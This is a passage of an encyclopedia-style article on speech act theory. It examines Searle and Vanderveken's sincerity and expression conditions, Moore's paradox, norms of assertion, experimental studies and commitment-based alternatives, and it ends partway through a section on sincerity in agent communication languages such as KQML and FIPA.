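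The conclusion depends mainly on the postulate, for which Searle and Vanderveken give a short argument (p. 91). The argument relies on the commitment that a speaker takes on by expressing a state. It shows that Ruth contradicts this commitment when she asserts ~S, but it does not show that she cannot do so. People sometimes contradict their commitments, and we usually conclude that they have said two things that don't fit together, not that they have failed to say one of them.

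The postulate does not follow from the postulate of possible sincerity alone, by which a speaker can express only states that she could have together. Ruth expresses the belief that it is raining and the belief that she does not believe it, and a person could have both. The manager who rejects every older applicant believes that older workers are less capable, and also believes that he does not believe this. The postulate would follow if nobody could have a belief without believing that she has it, as Vanderveken later assumed. Ruth would then believe that she believes it is raining, and could not also believe that she does not. So ruling out Moorean assertions requires either a separate postulate or a doubtful assumption about self-knowledge.

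### Moorean sentences and other self-defeating acts

Searle and Vanderveken describe several ways in which an act can be self-defeating, so that no speaker could succeed in it (pp. 151–152). It may be impossible to achieve the act's point with the given content, as with "I promise you not to keep this promise." It may also be impossible to achieve the point in the required mode, as with "I order you to disobey all orders," where the speaker invokes her authority to tell the hearer to ignore authority. The content may be unsuitable for the force, as when someone apologises for Peano's arithmetic. Or it may be impossible to presuppose or express what the act requires, as with a promise both to go and not to go.

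The promise not to keep this promise is a much clearer case than Moore's sentence, because nothing the speaker did would count as keeping it. But the content of a Moorean assertion describes an ordinary situation, in which it is raining and Ruth hasn't noticed. Tom can assert that content, so the obstacle for Ruth must come from her being the speaker.

Vanderveken's 1980 paper on self-defeating acts uses another example, "I assert that I do not make any assertion." This also describes an ordinary situation, since most people make no assertions while they are asleep, but asserting it would make it false. Ruth's sentence is different, because only a sincere assertion of it guarantees that it is false. If she could assert it while lying about the rain, and it happened to be raining after all, everything she said would be true.

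Searle and Vanderveken note (p. 152) that people often use self-defeating acts to perform other acts indirectly, as when someone says sarcastically "You are right and consequently 2 + 2 = 5." They could say the same about a man who hears of a friend's death and says "He's dead, but I don't believe it." He is probably expressing shock rather than reporting his beliefs.

### Believing the opposite

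Ruth might instead say "It is raining, and I believe that it isn't." Philosophers such as Gregory call this the commissive version of a Moorean sentence, although the term here has nothing to do with promises. They call the version with "I don't believe that it is" the omissive version. Searle and Vanderveken's example is omissive, and it is not obvious that their postulates cover the commissive version.

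Ruth now claims to have a belief instead of denying that she has one, so the postulate on page 110 applies only if, in asserting that she believes it isn't raining, she also asserts that she doesn't believe it is. The first claim does entail the second under the theory's laws. If she believed both that it is raining and that it isn't, she would believe the conjunction, and according to the laws nobody believes a contradiction of that form.

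By the postulate on page 113, a speaker who asserts one proposition also asserts another that it entails only if a belief in the first contains a belief in the second. The argument therefore needs an extra principle, that anyone who thinks she believes a proposition also thinks she doesn't believe its negation. None of the five laws for mental states implies this. It is plausible for people who have considered the question, but someone might be sure she holds a belief without having asked herself whether she also holds the opposite one.

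The same result would follow from a different principle, that nobody can be wrong in thinking that she believes something. In saying "I believe that it isn't raining", Ruth would then express the belief that it isn't raining, as well as the belief that she has that belief. She would therefore be expressing both the belief that it is raining and the belief that it isn't. Nobody can have those two beliefs together, so the postulate of possible sincerity rules this out. But the new principle is less plausible than the first, because people can be wrong about what they believe. The manager, for example, may think he believes that older workers are just as capable as younger ones when he doesn't.

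### Norms of assertion

Many philosophers explain Moore's paradox by a norm of assertion, a rule about what people may properly assert. Zheng and colleagues give two candidates, "Assert only what you believe" and "Assert only that for which you have proper justification". Timothy Williamson defends a third, that people should assert only what they know.

On the belief norm, Ruth should not say that it is raining unless she believes it, so in the second half of her sentence she admits to breaking the norm in the first half. The knowledge norm implies the stronger claim that nobody could ever properly assert an omissive Moorean sentence. If Ruth knows that it is raining, she believes that it is. The second half of her sentence is then false, so she cannot know it as well.

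The knowledge norm also explains why it sounds wrong to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Searle and Vanderveken's postulates do not, because on their account an assertion expresses belief and not knowledge. The postulates can, however, explain what is wrong with "It is raining, but I have no reason to think so." Having reasons is a preparatory condition of assertion, and Searle and Vanderveken hold that a speaker cannot deny a preparatory condition of an act while performing it (p. 110).

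The justification norm is the most permissive of the three. Ruth could in principle have good evidence both that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is, and then the norm would allow her to assert both.

Experiments have not settled which norm people follow. Several studies seemed to show that people think a speaker is entitled to assert only what is true, which would support the knowledge norm. In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) question these studies for treating judgements about what someone "should say" as evidence about which assertions are proper. The worry is reasonable, since a participant might think someone should say something because it is useful or kind.

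Norms explain why Moorean assertions are improper, but not why they would be impossible. A liar breaks all three norms and still makes an assertion, as Searle and Vanderveken accept. This makes their treatment of Moorean sentences look strange. On their account, if Ruth tells Tom "Your letter is in the post" while thinking that it is in her bag, she succeeds in asserting this. If she adds "but I don't believe it is", she is more honest with him, yet she now fails to make at least one of the two assertions.

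A defender of the postulate could reply that the second half of her sentence cancels the first, so she makes no claim about the letter. This may be right in some cases, but a speaker can also weaken a claim without cancelling it. In *Counterevidentials*, Caponetto and Marsili discuss remarks in which a speaker claims something and then immediately questions her evidence for it, such as "The shop is open until six, though I may be thinking of last year's hours." They argue that these remarks are odd, but that hearers can accept them as attempts to soften the claim. Such remarks resemble Moorean sentences but differ from them, because a speaker can doubt her evidence without denying that she believes what she said.

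### The frightened walker

*Just Another Article on Moore's Paradox, but We Don't Believe That* (Fileva and Brakel 2019) describes a case where a Moorean assertion seems reasonable. Luke is on the Skywalk, a glass walkway, and says "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case in more detail. The walker knows that the walkway has passed its inspections and that many people have crossed it safely, but she notices that she keeps stepping back and still expects the glass to give way.

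Fileva and Brakel argue that the two halves of Luke's statement require different kinds of evidence. Engineering tests are the right evidence for the first half, which is about the walkway, but the second half is about Luke, and his own reactions are evidence of what he believes. Fileva and Brakel appeal to the dual-process theory of the mind, which distinguishes fast, automatic processes from slower, deliberate reasoning. On this theory, Luke can reason that the glass will hold while automatic processes keep giving him the impression that it won't.

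The philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposed a norm in 2007 that would permit Luke's statement. As Zheng and colleagues state it, a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. She does not have to believe it. Luke can meet this condition for both halves of his statement.

Even if Luke is entitled to say everything he says, it may be irrational for him to remain unconvinced. If he has considered the evidence and has nothing to set against it, one might think that he ought to believe the walkway is safe. Fileva and Brakel think that his state of mind can be rational. They contrast it with the beliefs of certain psychiatric patients, which have a similar structure but are not rational.

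It is also doubtful that Luke lacks the belief. If he would happily let his daughter walk across, it seems more natural to say that he believes the walkway is safe and is frightened anyway. "I don't believe it is" would then be false, or just a way of saying that it doesn't feel safe. Gregory argues that someone who sincerely asserts a proposition is justified in thinking that she believes it. If that is right, Luke has a reason to reject the second half of his statement once he has sincerely asserted the first.

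But even if Luke is wrong about his own mind, he seems to have made both assertions. If the engineers had condemned the walkway, a companion who relied on his word could complain that he had said it was safe. She could also argue with him about whether he believes it. The case is therefore good evidence that someone can successfully make a Moorean assertion. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that such assertions are odd, since we need to hear about Luke's fear before his remark makes sense.

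Searle and Vanderveken could give up their postulate and still explain the oddness. Suppose that Ruth can succeed in asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Her assertion is non-defective only if she believes that it is raining, and satisfied only if she doesn't, so it can't be both. If she is sincere, what she says is false. Likewise, if someone says "I promise to come but I do not intend to come" and the promise is sincere, the assertion that goes with it is false.

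This explanation needs only Searle and Vanderveken's definitions and their law that a belief in a conjunction contains a belief in each part. It also extends to "It is raining, and I believe that it isn't." If Ruth says this sincerely, she believes that it is raining, and if what she says is true, she believes that it isn't. By their laws nobody can believe both, so this version needs no extra principle about self-knowledge. The weaker explanation therefore seems preferable to the postulate, and it allows that Luke has asserted what he appears to assert.

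### Experiments with human participants

Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, report six experiments with 600 participants in total. They compared Moorean sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't think that" with contradictions ("It is raining, but it isn't") and with ordinary sentences ("It is raining, but it's okay"). Participants rated the Moorean sentences between the other two on a seven-point acceptability scale. The order was the same whether the speaker was a person or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT.

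This ranking is a little awkward for the formal theory, which classes both contradictions and Moorean assertions as acts that cannot succeed. The weaker explanation fits the ranking better. An ordinary assertion can be both sincere and true. A Moorean assertion can be true, or it can be sincere if the speaker is wrong about her own beliefs, but it can't be both. An open contradiction can't be true, and by Searle and Vanderveken's laws nobody can sincerely assert one. However, participants rated acceptability rather than success, and some may have given Moorean sentences a middling score because they imagined a special situation like Luke's.

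Acceptability rose when the first half of the sentence reflected a perspective other than the speaker's, as in "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", though it remained below that of ordinary sentences. The speaker is presumably reporting the timetable, not expressing her own belief about when the train will arrive. Searle and Vanderveken could accept this explanation. They could also explain why, in an example from Zheng and colleagues, a pupil can read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add "but I don't believe that". The pupil has not asserted that the gate is closed, so she has not expressed the belief she denies having.

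Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández conclude that Moorean sentences are unacceptable because of mindreading, the ordinary process of working out what other people think. A hearer takes the first half as a sign of what the speaker believes, then finds that the second half conflicts with that belief. For Searle and Vanderveken, the speaker expresses the belief in performing the act, whatever the hearer infers. The two accounts seem to differ about a hearer who already knows the speaker lacks the belief. If Tom knows that Ruth doesn't think it is raining, he has no reason to infer from her words that she does, so on the mindreading account her sentence should sound better to him. On Searle and Vanderveken's account it should sound just as bad. An experiment that varied what hearers knew in advance could help decide between them.

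Willemsen and Baumgartner (2026), in *Moral Language and Moore's Paradox*, asked whether moral statements express disapproval in the way that ordinary statements express belief. Some philosophers, called expressivists, hold that they do. If so, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should be about as bad as a Moorean sentence. Their preregistered study had 1,200 participants, who judged whether sentences made sense. The sentences varied in four ways:

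- The moral term was either thin (purely evaluative, like "wrong") or thick (partly descriptive, like "cruel").
- The evaluation was positive or negative.
- The sentence was in the first or third person.
- The attitude in question was belief or disapproval.

In Willemsen and Baumgartner's study, participants largely accepted sentences in which a speaker calls an action wrong but denies disapproving of it. Willemsen and Baumgartner conclude that moral language does not express disapproval in the way that declarative language expresses belief. This fits Searle and Vanderveken's theory, in which every assertion expresses belief in its content. Under the theory's postulate of inclusion, "Murder is wrong" would also express disapproval only if nobody could believe that murder is wrong without disapproving of it.

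Soria-Ruiz and Franzén got a different result in four earlier studies, reported in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*. Their participants mostly found "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" unacceptable, though less so than "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong." The two teams therefore agree that denying the belief is worse than denying the disapproval, but disagree about how bad denying the disapproval is. It may seem odd because people who think murder is wrong nearly always disapprove of it, so we are surprised when someone says she doesn't. If surprise alone can make a sentence sound odd, the oddness of denying a mental state is not enough to show that the speech act expresses it.

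## Objections to tying speech acts to mental states

For Searle and Vanderveken, a speech act succeeds only if the speaker expresses a certain mental state, and it is non-defective only if the speaker also has that state. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Truth, Force, and Knowledge in Language*, complains that Searle sometimes uses "sincerity condition" for both requirements. They need to be kept apart because an objection to one may not apply to the other. If sincerity required only that the speaker express a belief, every assertion would be sincere, since on Searle's view every assertion expresses a belief.

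### Officers and spokespersons

Suppose a colonel orders a captain to have his men dig trenches on a hill. The captain thinks the work is pointless and hopes the men will get out of it, but he tells his sergeant, "Have the men dug in by six." On Searle and Vanderveken's account, an order expresses a desire that the hearer obey. If the captain keeps his doubts to himself, Searle and Vanderveken can easily explain how he succeeds in giving an order. He is simply insincere, expressing a desire he lacks.

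Their account also implies that the captain's order is defective, which is harder to accept. The sergeant has an ordinary order from an officer with the authority to give it. If he later learned what the captain had been hoping, he might be surprised, but he would have no complaint like the one Tom has when he learns that Ruth never meant to keep her promise.

Declarations raise the same problem. A registrar may marry a couple although she thinks they are making a mistake and would rather not marry them. According to Searle and Vanderveken, a declaration expresses a desire to bring about what it declares (p. 113), so her declaration is defective, even though the marriage is fully valid. Tsohatzidis points out that Searle first denied that declarations express mental states and later affirmed it.

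One reply is that people often want something only as a means to something else. The registrar wants to marry the couple because she wants to do her job, much as someone with toothache wants to see the dentist. This accounts for most reluctant officials, but not for the captain, who hopes the men won't dig.

A better reply is that the captain isn't speaking only for himself. A clearer case is a car company's spokesperson who announces, "Our brakes are safe," but knows nothing about brakes and has no opinion on whether these are safe. If she is the speaker, her statement is insincere by Searle and Vanderveken's definition, although she is doing her job properly. If the company is the speaker, sincerity depends on whether the company believes its brakes are safe.

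Jennifer Lackey, in *Group Assertion* (2018), argues that a group can assert something even when no individual does. Her central case is that of someone who has the authority to speak for the group. This explains how a company can lie through an honest person. If the directors know that the brakes fail in cold weather but tell the spokesperson that the brakes are safe, she may believe this and repeat it in public. She is sincere, yet it is natural to say that the company has lied.

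So the sincerity condition still seems to apply, but to the company. Searle and Vanderveken's contexts of utterance contain a single speaker, who has to be present where the utterance takes place, so they would need a small change to allow for this. One could add the party the speaker is speaking for, and apply the sincerity condition to that party. The captain's order would then express the army command's desire, and he could tell the sergeant "I don't want you to do this" without disowning that desire.

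This repair works only if companies and armies have beliefs and desires, or something close to them. Most of the car company's employees have no opinion about the brakes, so the company's belief can't be whatever most of them think. Perhaps it is what the directors have agreed to treat as true in running the business, even if each of them privately doubts it. Many philosophers would call this acceptance rather than belief. Schiller, in *Directing Thought*, suggests that the function of assertion is to signal that others can rely on us to act as though something is true. That fits the spokesperson's announcement, which lets customers know that the company will stand behind its brakes. But if acceptance is enough, Searle and Vanderveken have named the wrong mental state, at least for official statements.

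### Openly disowning a state

Tsohatzidis's own counterexamples, first published in 1994, involve people who speak only for themselves. One man says that he doesn't believe he was at a certain place, but asserts that he was, because a video shows him there. Another doesn't believe he has a virus, but asserts that he does, because the experts are unanimous. A third doesn't want someone to do a dirty job, but asks her to do it because nobody else can and it matters greatly to the country.

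Tsohatzidis finds these remarks perfectly acceptable. If asserting something meant presenting oneself as believing it, he argues, the man in the video would be presenting himself as both believing and not believing that he was there. His remark would then be as incoherent as "I don't believe I was there, but because of the video I believe I was", and it isn't.

This comparison proves less than Tsohatzidis thinks. Someone who says he both believes and doesn't believe something gives two contradictory reports about his own mind. On Searle and Vanderveken's account, the man who asserts that he was there expresses a belief without reporting one, so his remark need not be as incoherent. It does conflict with their postulate that a speaker cannot express a mental state and deny having it. But they could give up that postulate and still hold that every assertion expresses a belief.

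They could also question what these speakers are denying. The man in the video may mean only that he has no memory of being there. The man with the dirty job probably means that he wishes the job weren't necessary. He would still rather she did it, all things considered, and that seems to be the kind of wanting that matters for a request.

These replies don't entirely remove the difficulty. Suppose the man in the video makes it clear that he remains unconvinced and is only deferring to the recording. It would be strange to insist that he is presenting himself as convinced. So either he asserts something without expressing a belief in it, or "express" means something weaker than presenting oneself as having the mental state.

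Tsohatzidis's example of a promise is less persuasive. A man expects to die today, but his friend insists that the man will be alive tomorrow. The man says he doesn't intend to call the friend tomorrow, but promises to do so. He sounds as if he is humouring the friend. He also denies that he will be able to call, so it is hard to see what the friend could rely on. Promising seems more closely tied to intention than asserting is to belief.

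Tsohatzidis explains the oddity of ordinary Moorean sentences by appealing to deception. Everyone knows that people usually believe what they assert, so asserting what one doesn't believe is a good way to mislead others about one's beliefs. But a deception is unlikely to work if the speaker announces it. Someone who says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" therefore looks like a would-be deceiver who is defeating his own purpose. The man in the video doesn't look like a deceiver, so his remark sounds fine.

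This explanation fits poorly with Tsohatzidis's own account, on which hearers suspect deceit only when they have no evidence to the contrary. A speaker who admits her disbelief while making the assertion has given her hearer such evidence. He may wonder why she made the assertion, but he has little reason to think that she was trying to fool him.

Apologies, thanks and congratulations pose a more serious problem for the theory, because Searle and Vanderveken define the expressive point itself as expressing an attitude. In one of Tsohatzidis's examples, a speaker apologises for doing something painful to the hearer. She adds that she does not regret it and cannot pretend to, because it was the only way to keep him alive. In another, someone congratulates a friend on a promotion he badly wanted, but cannot be glad about it because she knows it will ruin his health.

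One could reply that these speakers do express the right attitude, but towards something slightly different. The first regrets the pain, not her decision to cause it, and the second is glad that her friend got what he wanted. This is plausible, but it creates a new problem for Searle and Vanderveken, who say that an act and the state it expresses generally have the same content (p. 18). If the first speaker apologises for doing the painful thing, she should be expressing regret about doing it. *Emotional states and linguistic events* (1993) argues that all their analyses of this type are defective, and that this failure disturbs the theory's overall structure.

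Tsohatzidis aims these examples at the success condition. He does not object to saying that speakers should have the relevant states, if this means that hearers assume they do until there is evidence against it. But one could also use the example of the man in the video against the non-defectiveness condition. Because he lacks the belief, Searle and Vanderveken must call his assertion defective, even though he has hidden nothing and misled nobody.

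### What it is to express a state

Searle and Vanderveken don't define what it is to express a mental state. Vanderveken later tried to be more specific, holding that someone who performs a directive is committed to expressing the corresponding desire by an exclamation. Kissine (2009), in *Illocutionary Forces and What Is Said*, finds this absurd, because a person who says "Close the window, please" isn't committed to exclaiming how much she wants it closed.

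Bach and Harnish (1979), in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, define expressing an attitude as intending the hearer to take one's utterance as a reason to think that one has that attitude. The intention must also be reflexive, meaning that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise it as one he is meant to recognise. The definition works well for ordinary lies. When Ruth lies to Tom by saying that his letter is in the post, she intends him to take her words as a reason to think that she believes it.

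Bach and Harnish also hold that a statement expresses two attitudes, a belief and an intention that the hearer share it. A request expresses a desire that the hearer do something and an intention that he do it because of that desire. A case from Kissine suggests that this account requires too much. A boss needs a letter written and orders an employee to write it. The boss knows that the employee rarely obeys, and plans to use the disobedience as a reason for firing her. Kissine regards the order as sincere, although the boss doesn't intend it to have any effect on the employee. On Bach and Harnish's account, the boss would lack one of the attitudes she expresses. Searle and Vanderveken require only the desire, which she has.

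The definition also has trouble with speakers who expect not to be believed. Suppose Tom is sure that Ruth stole his bicycle, and thinks she would deny it whether or not she had. Ruth didn't steal it, and she tells him "I didn't take it" even though she knows he won't treat anything she says as evidence. A footnote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people can intend a result only if they think it is within their power. So Ruth can't intend Tom to take her words as a reason to think anything, but she has surely made an assertion. The same footnote discusses a father who talks to his newborn daughter without aiming to change what she or anyone else believes.

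Bach and Harnish might reply that Ruth needs Tom only to recognise her intention, not to act on it, because they think an illocutionary intention aims only at recognition. But she has to have the intention before he can recognise it. Siebel (2003), in *Illocutionary Acts and Attitude Expression*, likewise thinks the definition has serious problems because it requires intentions of a peculiar kind.

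Other definitions demand less of the speaker's intentions towards her hearer. Harris, Fogal and Moss discuss one by Wayne Davis in *Speech Acts: The Contemporary Theoretical Landscape*. For Davis, to express a thought is to do something in order to indicate that one has it, where indicating means giving strong but defeasible evidence. Expressing a thought in this sense doesn't require an audience. But leaving out the hearer makes some speech acts hard to tell apart. Harris, Fogal and Moss imagine a trader with a phone at each ear who shouts "Sell!", telling one broker to sell his Apple stock and the other to sell his Google stock. He gives two orders with one word, and they are distinguished by whom he is addressing.

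Siebel argues that Davis's definition is too weak to explain what an illocutionary act is, because it doesn't exclude people who only pretend to perform one. For example, Ruth might imitate a weather forecaster at dinner, saying "Rain all week!" in a silly voice, so that her friends will gather that she really expects rain. She indicates her belief without making a forecast. This isn't a problem for Searle and Vanderveken, who treat expression as one condition among several. But Siebel also thinks that Davis's definition casts doubt on whether expression is necessary, which would be a problem for them. When Ruth denies taking the bicycle, she knows that a thief would say the same, so she isn't speaking to give Tom evidence of what she believes.

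Mitchell Green holds that speakers express their thoughts by intentionally and openly making them manifest, or showing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing a related proposal, that "show" is factive, meaning that one can't show what isn't there. So Ruth can't show a belief that the letter is in the post if she doesn't have it. If we put this definition into Searle and Vanderveken's success condition, liars don't assert anything, and Hippolytus's excuse becomes valid again. Their theory needs a notion of purporting to show a belief, which a speaker can do whether or not she has it.

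Kissine suggests instead that a speech act represents a mental state. For example, "I won't be working here for long" may represent either the speaker's belief that she will lose her job or her intention to leave it. "Water!" may represent a desire to drink or a belief that there is water nearby. Context determines which state the words represent, and the speaker need not be in that state.

The following table compares the four definitions on two cases.

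| Account | Does Ruth express a belief when she lies about the letter? | Does she express one when she truthfully denies taking the bicycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and Harnish | Yes | No |
| Davis | Yes | Probably not |
| Green | No | Yes |
| Kissine | Yes | Yes |

Kissine's definition gives the best results here, but it makes expression rather trivial. Anyone who presents P as the case thereby represents a belief that P, so requiring her to express the belief adds nothing. The definition also doesn't explain the difference between complaining and lamenting, since both have the content and direction of fit of an assertion. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish them by the dissatisfaction and sadness the speaker expresses.

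Searle and Vanderveken's book already contains a more promising idea, that a speaker who expresses a belief is committed to having it. One might therefore define expressing a mental state as committing oneself to having it. Ruth does so in both cases. Someone who laments the closure of a factory would be committed to being sad about it, while someone who complains about it would not. This definition would answer the objection that the success condition is vague, but not the objection based on the man in the video, who has made it clear that he isn't committing himself to believing anything.

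### Sincerity and self-deception

A manager who rejects every older applicant can succeed in asserting that older workers are just as capable as younger ones, and in doing so he expresses the belief that they are. But if he doesn't have this belief, he is lying by Searle and Vanderveken's definition, even though he thinks he is telling the truth.

The reverse case is just as much of a problem for the theory. Suppose the manager wants to please a prejudiced client and says that older workers are less capable. He thinks he is lying, but he does in fact believe what he says, so he is sincere by Searle and Vanderveken's test.

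Michael Ridge, in *Sincerity and Expressivism* (2006), proposes a different test: a speech act is sincere if the speaker believes that she has the state she believes the act expresses. This gives the right result in both cases, because the manager believes that he has an enlightened view of older workers. It also allows for mistakes about language. Someone learning English might think that "Commiserations!" is what one says to a bride. If she believes that the word expresses gladness and that she is glad, she is sincere by Ridge's test, which seems right because her mistake is about English.

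Andreas Stokke argues in *Insincerity* (2014) that an utterance is insincere when it communicates something that doesn't correspond to what the speaker consciously thinks, wants or intends. This test usually gives the same result as Ridge's, but the results can differ when a speaker learns about his own mind from outside evidence.

Suppose a colleague shows the manager his own hiring records, and the manager reluctantly accepts that he must believe older workers are less capable. But whenever he considers the question, he still judges that they are just as capable. If he says "Older workers are just as capable", he is insincere by Ridge's test, because he believes that he lacks the belief he expresses, but sincere by Stokke's, because he is saying what he consciously thinks. Stokke's verdict seems better. The manager isn't trying to mislead anybody about older workers, and it would be odder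 and no more honest for him to start telling people that they were less capable.

Ridge's test also requires speakers to have beliefs about their own beliefs. Harris, Fogal and Moss mention that three-year-olds can talk but routinely fail explicit tests of understanding false belief, although newer experiments suggest that even infants have some grasp of it. If a small child can say "The dog's gone" sincerely without thinking about her beliefs, Ridge's condition is too demanding. Stokke avoids this difficulty but has to account for absent-minded speakers. A woman who gives a stranger directions to the station while thinking about her dinner may not be consciously thinking about where the station is. She is still sincere, presumably because she would judge the directions correct if she considered them.

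All this affects only the non-defectiveness condition, and Searle and Vanderveken could keep that condition by distinguishing between lacking the expressed mental state and being insincere, which they treat as the same fault. A promise with a false presupposition can be defective without being dishonest. They could likewise say that the manager's assertion is defective, because he lacks the belief it expresses, but not insincere, because he consciously agrees with what he says. But we could then no longer use their definition of a non-defective act to tell who is being honest.

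### Responsibility in place of mental states

Navarro-Reyes reports in *Speech Acts, Criteria and Intentions* that Harnish later classified theories of speech acts as internalist or externalist, according to how much weight they give to the mental states of speakers and hearers. An externalist might define a speech act by what the speaker becomes responsible for, whatever is going on in her mind.

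William Alston worked out a theory of this general type in *Illocutionary Acts and Sentence Meaning* (2000). On his view, to perform an illocutionary act is largely to take responsibility for certain conditions, so that the speaker can be blamed if they don't hold. When Ruth promises to help Tom, she takes responsibility for being able to help, for Tom's wanting her help and for intending to give it. She can promise without having the intention, but Tom can then blame her for lacking it. This is close to what Searle said when he revised his analysis to include insincere promises. Alston extends the idea to the other conditions and to other types of act.

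Marsili applies this view to assertion. A speaker who asserts something presents it as true and takes responsibility for its truth. Others may then criticise her if it turns out to be false and may expect her to defend it if they challenge her. Harris, Fogal and Moss describe similar views. For Robert Brandom, an assertion entitles others to draw inferences from it and commits the speaker to justifying it. John MacFarlane adds a commitment to retract the assertion if it is found to be untrue.

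Retraction is good evidence that commitment matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that on Wednesday a person can take back a claim she made on Monday, though she can't take back a punch. Once she retracts the claim, she is no longer answerable for it, but the retraction doesn't change whether she believed it on Monday.

Commitment accounts also handle two of the hardest cases for Searle. The thorough deceiver, who says "I promise" while privately intending not to bind herself, is bound anyway, because she knowingly gives Tom the right to hold her to her word. The man in the video can vouch that he was there without vouching that he believes it. If he misread the date on the recording, others can still hold him to what he said.

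However, responsibility for the truth of P isn't enough to explain insincerity. Ruth still lies about the letter if, unknown to her, her brother has already posted it and what she says is true. So a commitment account must either also make speakers responsible for believing what they assert, as Alston makes them responsible for intending to do what they promise, or add a separate rule against lying. Either way, the account again includes mental states, as something a speaker can be blamed for lacking.

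Commitment accounts also need mental states to explain success. A parrot that says "I promise" isn't bound, and neither is someone repeating sounds in a language he doesn't know. Alston requires the speaker to take on her liability knowingly, which is still a mental requirement, though a weaker one than having or expressing the intention to keep a promise.

A defender of mental states can also argue that the commitments are real but secondary. Harris, Fogal and Moss suggest how someone who defines assertion as an attempt to produce a belief could explain them. A speaker who tried to make others believe something, but was unwilling to justify it or to withdraw it if it proved false, would be uncooperative. The commitment would then follow from the speaker's aim together with ordinary standards of cooperation. Harris, Fogal and Moss also note that Brandom and MacFarlane discuss only assertion,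 although Quill Kukla and Mark Lance have developed a related treatment of other acts.

The objection is therefore mainly to the success condition, and Searle and Vanderveken can accept much of it. They already define the commissive point as a commitment, and they would lose little by defining the expression of a mental state as one too. This would also make it easier for observers to check whether the condition is met, which is one reason some designers of languages for software agents prefer commitments to beliefs.

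### Force as a reason to believe or act

Kissine defines force by the reasons that an utterance provides. He starts from the common ground, everything that speaker and hearer mutually accept. This leaves some possibilities open. For example, Tom's letter may or may not be in the post. Ruth's utterance is an assertion that the letter is in the post if, in at least one open possibility, her utterance is both necessary and sufficient, other things being equal, for inferring that the letter is in the post.

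The definitions of the other forces have the same structure. A directive is a reason for the hearer to do something, so there must be an open possibility in which the utterance is necessary and sufficient for him to decide to do it. A commissive is a reason for the speaker to do something.

The reason doesn't need to have any effect. Suppose Tom is so contrary that he never believes what Ruth tells him, and they both know this. If the common ground leaves open whether the letter is in the post, Ruth can still assert that it is. The boss's order is likewise a reason to write the letter, even though she expects the employee to ignore it.

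Kissine explains promises by the way other people rely on what we say. "Tomorrow, I'll wash the windows" is on the face of it a prediction about the speaker's own action. If the hearer has no reason to doubt her intention, he will believe she is going to do it. If this matters to him and she doesn't do it, she will be responsible for misleading him, and people avoid those who let them down. So the prediction gives her a new reason to wash the windows, which remains even if she later loses the intention. By contrast, someone who remarks that he will wear a green shirt tomorrow usually gives himself no such reason, because nobody's plans depend on it.

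Kissine's theory also explains why some imperatives aren't directives. A visitor who tells a patient "Get well soon" isn't giving anyone a reason to act, and neither is someone who looks at the sky and says "Please, don't rain." Both utterances represent a desire but have no directive force. Searle and Vanderveken can also deny that these are directives, since neither speaker is trying to get anyone to act, but Kissine's theory shows how the same form of words can be used either to direct someone or only to represent a desire.

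Kissine's account is less successful with assertions of what everyone already accepts. If two people are standing in the pouring rain and one says "It's pouring", Kissine denies that she has made an assertion, because both already take it for granted. That may be right for small talk. But suppose a couple are quarrelling and one says "You were two hours late", which neither disputes. She seems to be asserting it, and her partner could hardly reply that she hasn't claimed anything.

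Kissine also says that a tautology such as "Either it is raining or it is not raining" can never have literal assertive force, because it is true in every possible world and so anyone can infer it without the speaker's help. The same argument would apply to mathematics. Kissine thinks that telling an eight-year-old that most formal systems are incomplete isn't a successful assertion, because the child can't make use of it. Presumably one could successfully assert it to an adult. But if it is a necessary truth, his argument about tautologies implies that nobody can assert it to anyone. He could avoid this by allowing possibilities in which people haven't worked out the consequences of what they accept, but he would then need another reason for excluding the tautology.

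Kissine keeps mental states in the theory, since he thinks that every direct and literal assertion, request or promise represents a belief, desire or intention. But he doesn't require the speaker to have that state, or to present herself as having it. This works well for success. If Tom has no cause to distrust Ruth, her lie gives him the same reason to believe that his letter is in the post as an honest statement would. But because the lie and the honest statement are alike in this respect, we can't use the definition to explain what is wrong with the lie, and still have to mention what Ruth believed.

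## Sincerity in languages for software agents

A software agent is a program that acts for somebody without step-by-step instructions, such as one that compares flights and books a seat. It often deals with programs that other companies built, so the programs need a shared language. The designers of agent communication languages modelled their messages on speech acts. Each message has a type, such as "inform" or "request", and a content, which correspond to F and P in Searle and Vanderveken's notation. The designers had to decide what counts as informing, and whether a program can inform another of something it doesn't believe.

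### Why designers gave programs beliefs

The first definitions came from research on planning. A planning program chooses an action based on its preconditions and effects. For example, a robot must be at a door to open it, and afterwards the door is open. In 1979 Cohen and Perrault described informing and requesting in the same way. They stated the preconditions and effects in terms of the participants' beliefs, desires and abilities, as *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains.

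With such definitions, a program can work out which messages to send. Suppose Ruth's travel software needs to find out whether a flight has a free seat. An "inform" message from the airline's program would give it a belief about this, so it requests one without a programmer having to script the exchange.

Describing programs in terms of beliefs also let designers ignore how each one stored its data. An early language called KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) treats every agent as a knowledge base. According to *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), agents can query each other's knowledge bases, tell each other facts to believe and give each other commands. One program might keep its facts in a table and another in a list of rules, but both can use the same messages.

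Labrou and Finin (1997), in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, defined KQML messages using beliefs and similar attitudes but gave no formal semantics for the attitudes themselves. They thought any such semantics would assume a model of agents that was unlikely to fit all agents. They accepted that without one, some interesting inferences could not be drawn.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards organisation founded in 1996, instead included a full logic of belief and intention in its standard and defined each type of message in that logic.

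### One message under the FIPA standard

In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) gives each message type a feasibility precondition, which has to hold before an agent sends the message, and a rational effect, which is the sender's reason for sending it. When agent *i* informs agent *j* that φ, these are:

- Feasibility precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Rational effect: Bⱼφ

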